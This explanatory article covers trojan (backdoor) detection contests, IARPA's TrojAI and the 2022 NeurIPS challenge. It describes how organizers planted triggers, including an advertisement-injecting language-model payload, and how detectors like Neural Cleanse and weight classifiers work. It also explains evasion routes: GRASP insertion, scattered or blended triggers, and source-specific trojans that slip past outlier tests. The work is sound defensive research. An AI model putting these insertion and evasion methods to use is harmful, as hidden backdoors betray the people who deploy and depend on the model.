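# Planted trojans in trojan detection contests: how the test models were made, what detectors learned from them, and whether the results carry over

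## Why trojan detection contests plant their own trojans

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as a clean one, so ordinary testing does not expose the trojan. Trojan detection means checking a model for such behaviour before anyone uses it.

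Two series of public contests have tested detectors at scale. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 and published the final report on it in January 2026. The Trojan Detection Challenge ran in 2022 and 2023 at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. In both, the organizers inserted the trojans themselves, so every score depends on their own record of what they inserted.

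### A sticker on a stop sign

The usual illustration comes from an early demonstration of the attack. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, worked with a set of 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs and a model that sorts signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They made copies of training images, pasted a small picture about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign, and relabelled the doctored stop signs as speed limits. A model that trains on this mixture learns the ordinary task and the exception together. The technique goes by the name of data poisoning. (The idea is a little older: Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, the organizers' account of the 2022 contest, also credit a 2013 paper by Arturo Geigel.)

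The model with a yellow square as its trigger classified 90.3% of the stop signs carrying that square as speed limits. The rate was 94.2% for a model triggered by a picture of a bomb and 93.7% for one triggered by a flower. On unaltered signs, the three models averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a model without a trojan. A buyer who checks accuracy on a private set of ordinary photographs would probably accept all three, because none of those photographs contains a trigger. Gu and colleagues then put a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the yellow-square model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

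In this example, the sticker is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target label, the class that the trojaned model outputs when the trigger is present. Payload is a broader term for whatever the model outputs when triggered, whether a class or text. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the trojan's maker intended, which was 90.3% for the yellow square.

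In a language model, both the trigger and the payload can be text. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, TrojAI's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes models that answer questions normally unless the prompt contains a certain word or phrase, in which case they follow the correct answer with an advertisement for a fictional product related to the question. The models composed new advertisements beyond those in their training examples, so there is no single target output to look for.

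Trojans also differ in which inputs they act on. An all-to-one trojan sends triggered inputs of any class to the same target label. A source-specific trojan acts on only one class, as the stop-sign attack was meant to. To make trojans source-specific, the TrojAI test team also put the trigger on images of other classes and kept their correct labels, which taught the model to ignore the trigger on those classes. Source-specific trojans give a detector more possibilities to search. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten possible targets for an all-to-one trojan but 90 ordered pairs of source and target. Gu and colleagues built a trojan for each of the 90 pairs, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, and each trojan failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

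A trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the trojan will fire by accident and raise suspicion, but it doesn't have to be artificial. IARPA's public programme page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but that an attacker has trained to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

### The task, and why nobody could collect the test cases

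In both TrojAI and the 2022 challenge, entrants had to decide whether a finished model contained a trojan without seeing any triggered inputs. The task represents the situation of a user who has bought a model from a contractor or downloaded it from a public library, and cannot inspect how it was trained. Preventing trojans by securing or monitoring the training data is impractical, according to IARPA, because today's public data sets are so vast. Retraining a downloaded model for a new purpose does not reliably remove a trojan either. When Gu and colleagues retrained part of a trojaned US traffic sign model on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the old trigger.

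In the formal version of the task given by Mazeika and colleagues, entrants receive pairs (f, y), where f is a whole neural network and y is 1 if it contains a trojan and 0 if it does not. They use these pairs to build a detector that predicts y for an unseen network. The detector may use ordinary inputs, such as clean photographs of signs, but never an input with the trigger, since only the attacker knows the trigger.

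Each example in such a contest is an entire trained network, and a contest needs thousands of them. The 2022 challenge used 8,000 for its detection and analysis tracks. TrojAI used 19,264 over its lifetime, roughly half of them trojaned, counting both the networks it released and those it held back for testing. Real attacks could not supply this many. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild.

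Even a large collection of suspicious models from the internet would not solve the problem, because the models would come without labels. Confirming a trojan requires finding its trigger, and certifying a model as clean requires ruling out every trigger an attacker might have chosen, which is not feasible for any model of interesting size. Organizers who train the models themselves know which ones they poisoned and with what, and they can measure the attack success rate directly. They can also vary one thing at a time, such as the trigger type or network architecture, to see what makes detection harder.

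The labels are still imperfect. "Clean" means only that the organizers inserted nothing, and ordinary training can produce trigger-like weaknesses, known as natural trojans. Reese and colleagues add that if a model keeps misclassifying some category, it can be hard to say whether the cause is a trojan or bad training. Adversarial examples, inputs that someone optimizes after training to fool a model that nobody has tampered with, can also look much like triggers. The TrojAI test team therefore made its models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could. This left 28,235 unused models that missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus. Such sorting is sensible, but it means that the models in a contest are a selected subset of those trained.

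### How detectors work, and how contests score them

Weight analysis examines a model's parameters without running the model. A typical detector computes summary numbers for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average or the norm (a measure of the weights' overall size), and checks for values that distinguish trojaned models from clean ones.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model, searching for a change to the input that forces a suspicious output. If a small patch makes the model assign many different images to one class, the detector treats the patch as a likely trigger and the model as likely to contain a trojan.

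A meta-network is a classifier trained on many labelled models to tell trojaned ones from clean ones. Some meta-networks feed each model a set of optimized inputs and classify its responses. Others take the model's parameters as input, so they are also a form of weight analysis.

Detection methods depend on the organizers' models to different degrees. A meta-network must be trained on a labelled collection of networks. According to Mazeika and colleagues, trigger inversion typically needs no training set of networks, although tuning its settings helps.

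Whatever its method, a detector outputs a suspicion score for each model, and the contests came to compare detectors mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random trojaned model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the detector tends to rank clean models as more suspicious. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't determine how high a score should be before a user rejects a model.

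### What a detector may have picked up

Contest organizers choose data, train models, insert trojans into some of them, discard the models that fail their checks and label the rest. This procedure is the insertion pipeline. A detector trained on the labelled models will use any difference that separates the trojaned models from the clean ones, whether or not the difference has to do with trojans as such.

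What a detector learns may be a function trace, which any trojan with the same function leaves, however it got into the model. Reese and colleagues include a possible example from a team at the University of California, San Diego. The last layer of a classifier has a row of weights for each class. Under an all-to-one trojan, the target class has to accept triggered inputs from every other class, a much wider range than an ordinary class accepts. The team found that positive weights generally accumulate in the target class's row as a result. This explanation suits a function trace because it starts from what the trojan does. However, it requires that the values entering the last layer not be negative, and it does not obviously extend to a source-specific trojan.

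A detector may instead pick up a method trace, which comes from one way of inserting trojans. Even trigger inversion, which seems to target the trojan's function directly, can rely on such a trace. Researchers in TrojAI found that the output of trojaned models often changes little in the neighbourhood of a triggered input, and that this smoothness lets a gradient-guided search find the trigger. They then devised GRASP, a way of inserting trojans that removes much of the smoothness but keeps the trojan. Trojans inserted this way evaded gradient-based detectors.

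Lastly, preparation traces come from how the organizers prepared the set and may have no connection with hidden behaviour. For example, the trojaned models may have gone through extra training steps that the clean ones did not. Or the organizers may have thrown out every trojaned model whose attack success rate was too low, without a comparable filter for the clean models, so that the remaining trojaned models differ from the clean ones because of the filter.

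Method traces and preparation traces are both artifacts, meaning differences between clean and trojaned test models that come from the insertion pipeline and may be absent from a trojan made another way. Only a function trace is sure to carry over, and only to trojans with that function. An artifact may carry over by luck. If real attackers poison data with the same published recipes that the organizers used, a detector of those recipes will catch them. But an attacker who knows about the detector can pick another recipe.

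It is also unclear how many function traces exist. In their digit classifiers, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters devoted to recognizing the trigger. They looked for similar filters in their traffic-sign models and found none, but they did find three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. They had used the same poisoning strategy both times, but the mark it left depended on the network and the task.

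### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose a contest set contains equal numbers of clean and trojaned models, and a detector's suspicion score is the norm of the weights in one layer (the square root of the sum of their squares). The norm averages 10.0 in clean models and 10.3 in trojaned models, and in both groups it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model has a larger norm than a randomly chosen clean one. The trojaned norm minus the clean norm averages 0.3, with a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.141. Zero is therefore 0.3/0.141 ≈ 2.12 standard deviations below the average. For a bell curve, the probability that the difference is above zero is about 0.98, which would be a high score for a contest entry.

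Now suppose the shift of 0.3 has nothing to do with the trojan. The organizers made the clean models by ordinary training and stopped. They made the trojaned ones by taking similar clean models and fine-tuning them, that is, training them further, on poisoned data. Any fine-tuning of that length would have raised the norm by 0.3, poison or no poison. The same detector then does as follows on other collections of models:

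| Trojaned models | Clean models | Average norms (trojaned, clean) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | Never fine-tuned (the contest set) | 10.3, 10.0 | 0.98 |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | Fine-tuned on harmless data | 10.3, 10.3 | 0.5 |
| Trained from scratch on poisoned data | Trained from scratch | 10.0, 10.0 | 0.5 |
| Trained from scratch on poisoned data | Fine-tuned on harmless data | 10.0, 10.3 | 0.02 |

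A user who sets the detection threshold halfway, at 10.15, would catch 93% of the trojaned models in the contest set, with 7% false alarms. Outside the contest, the same threshold would flag 93% of harmless fine-tuned models but only 7% of trojaned models trained from scratch.

Keeping the test models secret doesn't prevent this mistake if they come from the same pipeline as the training models, because both contain the 0.3 shift. To catch it, the organizers would have to change the pipeline, for instance by giving the clean models the same amount of harmless fine-tuning, and score the detector again. In the invented case, the score drops from 0.98 to 0.5.

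Mazeika and colleagues made the trojaned networks of the 2022 challenge by fine-tuning clean ones, with extra terms in the training objective to keep the trojaned and clean networks similar. Reese and colleagues report that fine-tuning many models from a single source made detection significantly easier, because a detector could subtract the source model's weights and examine what was left. Partly for this reason, TrojAI trained its models from scratch where it could.

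## TrojAI's first rounds, 2020 to 2022

IARPA presented TrojAI to possible contractors on 26 February 2019, published the formal announcement on 2 May and took proposals until 25 July. Work began in 2020. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), the agency first planned a two-year effort but extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of model and trojan removal as well as detection. ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the teams that built detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, ran the tests, and three other institutions helped it build the models and analyse the results.

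TrojAI assumed a buyer who has the whole trained network and a few clean example inputs but no training data, so cleaning poisoned data sets fell largely outside the programme. Reese and colleagues also excluded trojans that an attacker builds into the network's structure, reasoning that a buyer can compare the structure with the published design and ask about any difference. Every TrojAI trojan therefore lay in the weights of a network whose design looked ordinary.

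### From road scene to trojaned classifier

TrojAI started with image classifiers because they are convenient to attack and to search. Every step from the pixels to the output is differentiable, so a program can compute how a small change to each pixel would change the output, and use these gradients to look for a trigger.

The test team made its own images. For Round 1, described in NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, it had about 600 invented traffic signs, and each model learned to tell five of them apart. To make a training image, the team's software tilted a sign, as if a driver saw it from an angle, and pasted it onto a photograph of a road. It then varied the weather, the noise, and the sign's rotation, zoom and position, so that the model would have to recognize the sign under many conditions.

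For a trojaned model, the software also pasted a polygon onto some of the signs and changed their labels to the target class. The polygon had between three and twelve sides and a single random colour. It covered roughly 6% or 20% of the sign, plus or minus four percentage points, and the poisoned images made up about 10% or 50% of the images in the target class. The team then trained a network with one of three standard architectures on the clean and poisoned images, starting from random weights.

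A model had to classify more than 99% of ordinary images correctly to enter the set. Any trojan also had to work. The Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a catalogue entry for the programme's unreleased models, lists low attack success as one reason for excluding a model. Half of the 1,000 models in the Round 1 training set were labelled "poisoned".

A few of those labels were wrong because they recorded what the software was supposed to have done. A bug had left some "poisoned" models without any trigger, so a detector that correctly called them clean lost points. NIST lists four such models in the training set and two in the test set, though in an earlier notice it counted four in total, two in each set.

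NIST varied the architecture, the size of the polygon and the share of poisoned images to learn what makes a trojan hard to find. None of the three was strongly related to detectors' scores. Within the ranges NIST used, a small polygon was about as easy to find as a large one.

Round 2 varied the models and triggers more. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* describes models with 5 to 25 classes and more than twenty architectures, and trojans that attacked one class, two classes or all of them. The polygons now covered 2% to 25% of the image. In some models, the trigger was instead one of five colour filters, named after Instagram effects such as Gotham, Nashville and Kelvin, that altered the whole image.

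Later image rounds kept this base and added to it. Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, told entrants that the organizers were moving on partly because of concerns over false positives in the Round 2 data. Round 3 repeated the Round 2 design with adversarial training, which makes a model more resistant to adversarial examples. Round 4 made the triggers themselves more complicated, and Round 5 turned to text. Reese and colleagues give these sizes:

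| Round | Models and triggers | Public training set | Hidden test set | Holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five signs, polygons | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 to 25 signs, polygons or colour filters | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | As Round 2, with adversarial training | 1,008 | 288 | 288 |
| 4 | Several triggers per model, with conditions | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| 5 | Sentiment classifiers, words and phrases | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
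| 6 | Sentiment classifiers, words and phrases | 48 | 480 | 480 |

The rounds up to September 2022 account for 13,433 of the 19,264 models that the programme made, or about 70%.

Along with the models and labels, the public set in Round 2 included a picture of each polygon trigger and a file recording how the team had built each model. In Round 3, according to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, it also included example images with the trigger applied. Although the triggers in the test models were hidden, entrants could study hundreds of triggers from the same source.

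### Triggers with conditions

TrojAI's *Round4 Is Now Live* (2020) announced that a model could now contain several triggers and that a trigger could be conditional. Reese and colleagues describe three types of condition. A class-conditional trigger works only on one kind of sign, which makes the trojan source-specific. A location-conditional trigger works only in a certain place, such as the bottom left of the sign. A colour-conditional polygon might work only when it is red.

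One model could hold up to four triggers, each with its own source and target class. Two triggers could share a source, so that a red polygon turned class 2 into class 3 while a blue one turned it into class 4. The organizers had to keep such triggers visibly different, or the network would confuse them. Four was a practical limit because more triggers would have caused more accidental misclassification.

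The training data has to teach a condition of this kind. If a network sees polygons only on stop signs labelled "speed limit", the simplest rule it can learn is that a polygon means "speed limit", and the trojan will then fire on every sign. To prevent this, the training data also included correctly labelled signs of other classes with the polygon on them, which the network could fit only by taking account of both the polygon and the sign beneath it. As a result, no single patch sends all classes to the target, so a detector that searches for one using pooled images from every class may find nothing unusual.

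In 2022 the team adapted its image software to object detection, in which a model draws a labelled box around each object in a scene. A trigger could now delete a box, add a false one, move one or change its label. In one example, the model misses the one zebra carrying the trigger but still detects the rest of the herd. These rounds were among the first in which the team started training from public pre-trained networks instead of random weights.

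### Trigger words and phrases

The language rounds began in March 2021 with sentiment classification, in which a model labels a text as positive or negative. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the Round 6 models learned this from product reviews. Later rounds covered named-entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organizations) and extractive question answering, in which the model picks out the answer from a given passage.

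The method for text was the same as for images, with a word or short phrase in place of the polygon. Members of the test team chose the triggers by hand. Some were combinations of words that meant nothing together, and others were common idioms. Almost nobody would type one of the meaningless combinations by accident, but a person reading the text might notice it. An idiom would pass unnoticed, but it would sometimes set off the trojan by accident.

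Each of these triggers was a piece of text inserted somewhere in the input. The programme never tried a text equivalent of the colour filter, such as using the style of a whole passage as the trigger. A detector could therefore search only for short strings. To the extent that the training and test models drew on the same list of phrases, it could also test phrases from the training models.

Text makes the search harder in another way, because words are discrete and a program can't change one slightly and follow the gradient. NIST's *Submission* shows that in Rounds 5 to 8, detectors also received each model's embedding, the component that turns pieces of text into lists of numbers. A program can run a gradient search over those numbers, but the result may not match any actual word.

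### Hidden tests on NIST's machines

Entrants never received the test models. A team packed its detector into a container, a single file holding the program and all the software it needs, and shared that file with NIST. The NIST server copied it to a virtual machine without a network connection and ran it once for each test model. Each time, the detector had to return its estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the model contained a trojan. If it crashed or ran out of time, NIST entered 0.5. NIST suppressed the detector's log messages because a program could otherwise have used them to leak information about the hidden models. Teams could debug their detectors on a separate server with two models from the public set.

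This was difficult for research groups, whose code often needs its author's help to run. Reese and colleagues considered sending the test models to the teams, but people could then have examined each model by hand, and the programme wanted automatic tools.

A hidden test set still leaks information through the scores. Teams could submit roughly every twelve hours, depending on the queue, and see how each version scored. A team that keeps whatever raises its score will slowly fit its detector to those particular models, even though it never sees them. To catch this, NIST kept the holdout set out of the regular scoring and ran detectors on it afterwards.

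NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports the first such check. All the containers NIST ran had met the programme's success criterion on the test set, an average loss below 0.3465. On the 100 holdout models, the best entry from the team IceTorch had a loss of 0.225 and an AUROC of 0.971. Perspecta also stayed below the loss limit, with 0.281 and 0.920. The other two teams, trojaicy and Cassandra-XF, exceeded it, with losses of 0.399 and 0.414 and AUROCs of about 0.895.

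NIST concluded that the teams had not, collectively, overfitted the test set. That seems fair, since entries picked for their good test scores can be expected to do somewhat worse on the holdout set, and with so few models the margins of error on the two higher losses were about 0.12. But all three sets came from one pipeline. For Rounds 2 and 3, NIST wrote that it drew the test models from "an identical generating distribution" to the training models. A holdout set from the same pipeline can't show whether a detector has adapted to single-coloured polygons on invented signs.

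The organizers later made the public training sets much smaller to push teams towards detectors that need few examples. For example, the set shrank from 1,656 models in Round 5 to 48 in Round 6. The smaller set made it harder to train a meta-network, but entrants could still learn from the 48 models what the triggers looked like.

### Clipped probabilities

That success criterion used cross-entropy loss. If a detector gives probability p that a model contains a trojan, its loss on that model is −ln p when the model is trojaned and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. The score is the average over all test models. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores ln 2, or about 0.693, so the limit of 0.3465 was half that.

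The penalty for a mistake depends heavily on how confident the detector was. If it gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being trojaned, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. At 0.99 the penalty is 4.6, and at 1 it is infinite, which makes the detector's average penalty infinite too.

Take an invented detector that is right about 90 of 100 models, half of them trojaned, and makes five of its ten mistakes on each half. It has only two outputs, one for "trojaned" and one for "clean". Its judgments stay the same in every row below, and only the two numbers that express them change:

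| Outputs for "trojaned" and "clean" | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Average loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite | 0.90 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.105 | 2.30 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.223 | 1.61 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

With outputs of 0.999 and 0.001, the detector does about as badly as one that always answers 0.5. Its maker can add a line of code that raises outputs below 0.1 to 0.1 and lowers outputs above 0.9 to 0.9. The detector then meets the success criterion, although it is no better at finding trojans. Reese and colleagues report that teams quickly learned to clip their probabilities in this way and spent significant time on calibration.

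Clipping is largely legitimate, because an answer of 0.9 accurately reflects the reliability of a detector that is right nine times in ten, and cross-entropy is designed to reward accurate probabilities. The average loss in the example is lowest when the clipping level equals the error rate. But teams could estimate that error rate from the contest's models, and they knew that half of those models had trojans. Someone checking models downloaded from a public library, where perhaps one in many thousands has a trojan, could not use the same numbers.

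NIST added other measures to the leaderboard, including the Brier score in Round 3. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, so the penalty for any single answer is at most 1. The programme eventually made AUROC its main measure because it wanted to compare how well detectors separate trojaned models from clean ones. AUROC is the same in every row of the example.

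AUROC does not correct for the origin of the test models. NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, warns that the scores apply only to the specific data set and do not indicate a detection algorithm's general quality.

### Searching for the trigger

Reese and colleagues judged that trigger inversion became the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models got larger. Bolun Wang and colleagues published the standard version, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It compares how much of an image has to change before the model switches to each class.

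Neural Cleanse takes each class in turn and supposes that it is the target, t. It then looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which determines how far the pattern replaces the original image there. The pattern holds the replacement colours. Applied to an image x, they produce

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. Starting from random values, a gradient search adjusts m and Δ to make the following sum as small as possible:

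(average loss of the model on the altered images x′, with t as the right answer) + λ · (sum of the entries in m)

The first part pushes the altered images into class t. The second penalizes the size of the mask, and the weight λ sets the balance between the two. The program adjusts λ as it runs to make the patch as small as possible while keeping nearly all the images in class t. The same m and Δ have to work for every image, as a real trigger would.

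The search yields one mask per class, and Neural Cleanse then checks whether any mask is abnormally small. It measures how far each mask's size is from the median size, then multiplies the median of those distances by 1.4826 to get a unit comparable to a standard deviation for a bell curve. If a mask is more than two of these units below the median size, Neural Cleanse flags its class as a likely target.

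Suppose a five-sign model gives mask sizes of 4,100, 3,800, 4,000, 350 and 4,200 pixels. The median is 4,000. The distances from it are 100, 200, 0, 3,650 and 200, and their median is 200, which makes one unit about 297. The fourth class lies 12.3 units below the median size, far beyond the limit, so Neural Cleanse reports a trojan.

The outlier test works only if most classes are not targets. If four of the five were targets, the mask sizes might be 350, 400, 450, 500 and 4,000. Because small masks would be normal for this model, the smallest would lie only about 1.3 units below the median. The only outlier would be the large mask of the untouched class, and the model would pass as clean.

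Source-specific trojans cause a different problem, the time it takes to search every pair of source and target classes. For the largest models in Rounds 2 and 3, which had 25 classes, that means 600 searches instead of 25. In Round 3, a detector had 36 hours for 288 models, or seven and a half minutes per model, which would have left three quarters of a second for each of 600 full searches.

K-Arm, which Guangyu Shen and colleagues at Purdue University published in 2021, saves most of this work by not finishing unpromising searches. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing a row of slot machines has to find the best one without spending too much on the others. In K-Arm, each arm is a candidate, either a target class or a pair of classes. K-Arm runs a few steps of the same mask-and-pattern search on every candidate, then repeatedly picks the most promising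 one for a few more steps, judging by how small its mask is and how fast it is shrinking. Occasionally it picks at random instead, in case the mask for the real trigger shrinks slowly at first. Most of the computing time goes to a handful of candidates, which makes it practical to scan a model with many classes.

K-Arm searches in a different order from Neural Cleanse but looks for the same thing, a compact patch with a fixed appearance. TrojAI's polygons fitted that description very well because each was one connected shape in one colour. *TAD* (2021) sped up its search by explicitly using the fact that trigger pixels tend to lie together. This cut the average time per model to 7.1 minutes, with an AUROC of 0.91 on public TrojAI data. An attacker could remove this speed advantage by scattering the trigger's pixels across the image.

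### Why colour filters escaped the search

A colour filter changes every pixel, so the mask would have to cover the whole image to imitate it, which the size penalty prevents. The pattern Δ can't imitate it either, because Δ holds the same colours for every picture, whereas a filter's output depends on the original colours. A sepia filter, for example, turns a blue sky into one shade and a green tree into another. Neural Cleanse may therefore find that the target class of a filter trojan needs about as large a patch as any other class, and fail to detect the trojan.

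Sikka, Sur and colleagues argued in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) that nobody could reverse-engineer such triggers without unreasonable assumptions about what they look like. But NIST named all five filters used in the contest, so a detector could apply each one to the clean example images and check whether the model's predictions shifted sharply towards one class. This would work on Round 2 and Round 3 models but fail on any other filter. *TAD* searches for patches and separately tests for triggers that consist of certain filter transformations.

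Scores fell only slightly after the organizers introduced filters as triggers. The jiachengyu code repository lists an AUROC of 0.91 on the Round 1 test set for Perspecta and 0.89 on the Round 2 test set for Perspecta-PurdueRutgers. On the holdout sets, the scores were 0.92 and 0.87. The teams and the numbers of classes and architectures also changed between rounds, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the filters. But they suggest that entrants, who had labelled examples of the new triggers, learned within a few months to detect trojans without relying on the localization assumption.

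Sikka and colleagues at SRI tried to detect trojans without searching for a trigger. For each clean image, their method calculates how much each neuron in the layer just before the output would have contributed to a class the model did not choose. They argued that in a trojaned model, a few neurons that encode the trigger will contribute strongly to the target class even when no trigger is present. The method finds the top neurons for each class and increases their activity step by step. Accuracy should collapse quickly in a trojaned model, as if the trigger had appeared, and fall more gradually in a clean one.

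They reported gains of about 10% over existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on collections totaling more than 1,000 models and including TrojAI data. The method doesn't use the trigger's shape, so it treats polygons and filters alike. It assumes that the trigger still works after small changes, and their proof that the trigger's effect concentrates in a few neurons depends on the model being trained for that robustness. TrojAI's triggers probably met this condition, because the test team heavily varied the angle, weather and noise.

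The paper describes its method as independent of how an attacker inserts the trojan. That is plausible for the step that excites the neurons. But the method also uses a neural network, trained on labelled clean and trojaned models, to determine how fast a fall in accuracy is suspicious, and that network could have learned artifacts in the accuracy curves.

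## The 2022 NeurIPS challenge and detectors that read only the weights

The trojans in TrojAI's first rounds came from plain data poisoning. The NeurIPS contest, which ran from July to November 2022, tested how well detection works when the person inserting the trojan also tries to hide it. On the website of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), the organizers wrote that this question was open because early work suggested that standard trojans were easy to detect, but Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had recently shown that in simple cases an attacker can design a practically undetectable one. The prize fund was $50,000, and 70 teams submitted entries.

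Two of the winning teams classified networks from their parameters, without running them, and scored almost perfectly. It is less clear what their detectors had learned to recognize.

### Four image collections and five tracks

The organizers trained networks on four standard image collections. They used five-layer convolutional networks for MNIST (handwritten digits), Wide Residual Networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object), and Vision Transformers for GTSRB (German traffic signs).

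The detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned, split equally into training, validation and test sets. The organizers spread the networks evenly over the four image collections, so a detector for one collection had 250 labelled training networks.

Half of the trojans responded to a patch, a rectangle of random black and white pixels whose size and position differed from network to network. The other half responded to a blended trigger, random noise mixed into the whole image. Every trojan was all-to-one, with a random target label. Because each trigger was a new random pattern, entrants couldn't compile a list of likely triggers, as TrojAI's entrants could with the five colour filters. The organizers made the trojaned networks by fine-tuning clean ones, keeping them similar to clean networks and training them to ignore incorrect triggers.

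Two further tracks used only trojaned networks, 2,000 in each. In one, entrants had to name the target label, and in the other, mark the area of the image that the trigger patch covered. In the evasion track, entrants had to make 200 trojaned digit networks that would escape detection. In the final round, the organizers tested detectors from the first track on 1,000 new digit networks, whose trojans they had inserted with a method from the evasion track.

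The organizers ran three published detectors as baselines: Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD. ABS stimulates a model's neurons to find ones that force a particular output. MNTD is a meta-network that classifies each model by its responses to optimized inputs.

According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ*, each team could submit five times a day on the validation set but only five times in total on the test set. The validation phase lasted about 90 days, which allowed up to about 450 submissions per team. The limit on test submissions made it hard to fit a detector to the test networks. As in TrojAI, though, the validation and test networks came from the same pipeline as the training networks.

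### Near-perfect detection, poor location

Mazeika and colleagues report the following test results, with AUROC as a percentage:

| Track | Measure | Winner | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | Exness, 99.98 | Neural Cleanse, 73.7 |
| Target label | Accuracy | HRI, 98.6 | Neural Cleanse, 55.7 |
| Trigger location | Overlap | HRI, 28.4 | Neural Cleanse, 6.6 |
| Evasion (lower is better) | Highest AUROC of three detectors | Di Tang, 49.3 | Organizers' own hard-to-detect trojans, 73.9 |
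| Final round | AUROC | Di Tang and IUB, 100.00 | Neural Cleanse, 60.3 |

The detection test set had 500 clean and 500 trojaned networks, giving 250,000 clean-trojaned pairs to rank. Exness's AUROC of 99.98 means it ranked about 50 of those pairs wrongly, compared with roughly 65,750 for Neural Cleanse. Two other teams came close, QCRI with 99.96 and HRI with 99.5.

Locating the trigger was much harder. The score was the area shared by the predicted and true patches, divided by the total area they cover. Two patches of equal size score 28.4% when about 44% of each lies inside the other. The second-placed team, PurdueRutgers, scored 28.1%. Exness, in third place, scored only 11.1%, even though it could tell almost perfectly whether a network had a trojan. A perfect score may be out of reach, because inserting one trojan can accidentally create other working triggers. Mazeika and colleagues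 thought they had limited this problem by training the networks to ignore incorrect triggers.

### From a network's weights to a short list of numbers

A network has far more parameters than each image it classifies has pixels. With only 250 labelled networks per collection, a classifier that uses every parameter as a separate input can easily find combinations that fit the labels by chance and don't help it classify new networks.

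Exness avoided this problem by computing a few simple statistics from the parameters of each layer. The team joined the statistics from all layers into one list, so that each network became a short row of numbers labeled "clean" or "trojaned", and then trained simple regressors on those rows. The simplest kind of regressor multiplies each statistic by a coefficient and adds up the results to get a suspicion score. Training sets the coefficients so that trojaned networks score high and clean ones score low. To check a new network, the detector computes the same statistics and applies the same coefficients.

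The organizers' account does not list the statistics. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists extreme values, moments (the average, the spread and related quantities) and norms as common choices in such contests.

Summaries of this kind can reveal a change that no single weight would show. If a layer had 100,000 independent, normally distributed weights, the standard error of their standard deviation would be 1/√(2 × 100,000) of its value, or about 0.22%. A trojan that increased the standard deviation by 1% would therefore shift it by about 4.5 standard errors. The margin would be smaller in practice, because real weights are not independent and clean networks also differ from one another.

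Statistics are also useful because they don't depend on the order of the weights, and the hidden units of a network have no natural order. If two units in a layer swap places along with all their connections, the weights change position but the network computes the same thing. A particular position therefore has no fixed meaning across networks that started from different random weights. But a layer with the weights −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.3 has an average of 0, a largest weight of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.27 in whatever order the weights appear.

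Huster and colleagues later ran a linear classifier on the contest's labelled networks and found that sorting the weights by size raised its AUROC from 54 to 87 for the digit networks and from 44 to 90 for the traffic-sign networks.

The IUB team, which tied for first place in the final round, fed the raw parameters to a deep time-series classifier, a type of neural network normally used on long sequences of measurements, such as heart recordings. Parameters listed in a fixed order also form a sequence, and the classifier learned which patterns in it separated clean from trojaned networks. All the final-round networks were digit classifiers, so the team needed to handle only one design.

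In Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), Pavel Pleskov, who ran the experiments on a computer on his balcony, recalled that he and two colleagues at the trading company went through three approaches to detection, devising a new one each time rivals began to catch up.

### Why trigger search did worse

Blended triggers, like TrojAI's colour filters, put Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage because its search penalizes large masks. A digit image has 784 pixels. If a trojan responds to noise mixed in at a strength of 10%, the mask must hold 0.1 at every pixel, which adds up to 78.4. That is the same penalty as for a solid patch of about 78 pixels, so the target class may not look unusually easy to reach. (The 10% is an invented figure.)

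Training against incorrect triggers probably also made the search harder. When an almost correct trigger has little effect on the network, a gradient search gets little signal that it is getting closer.

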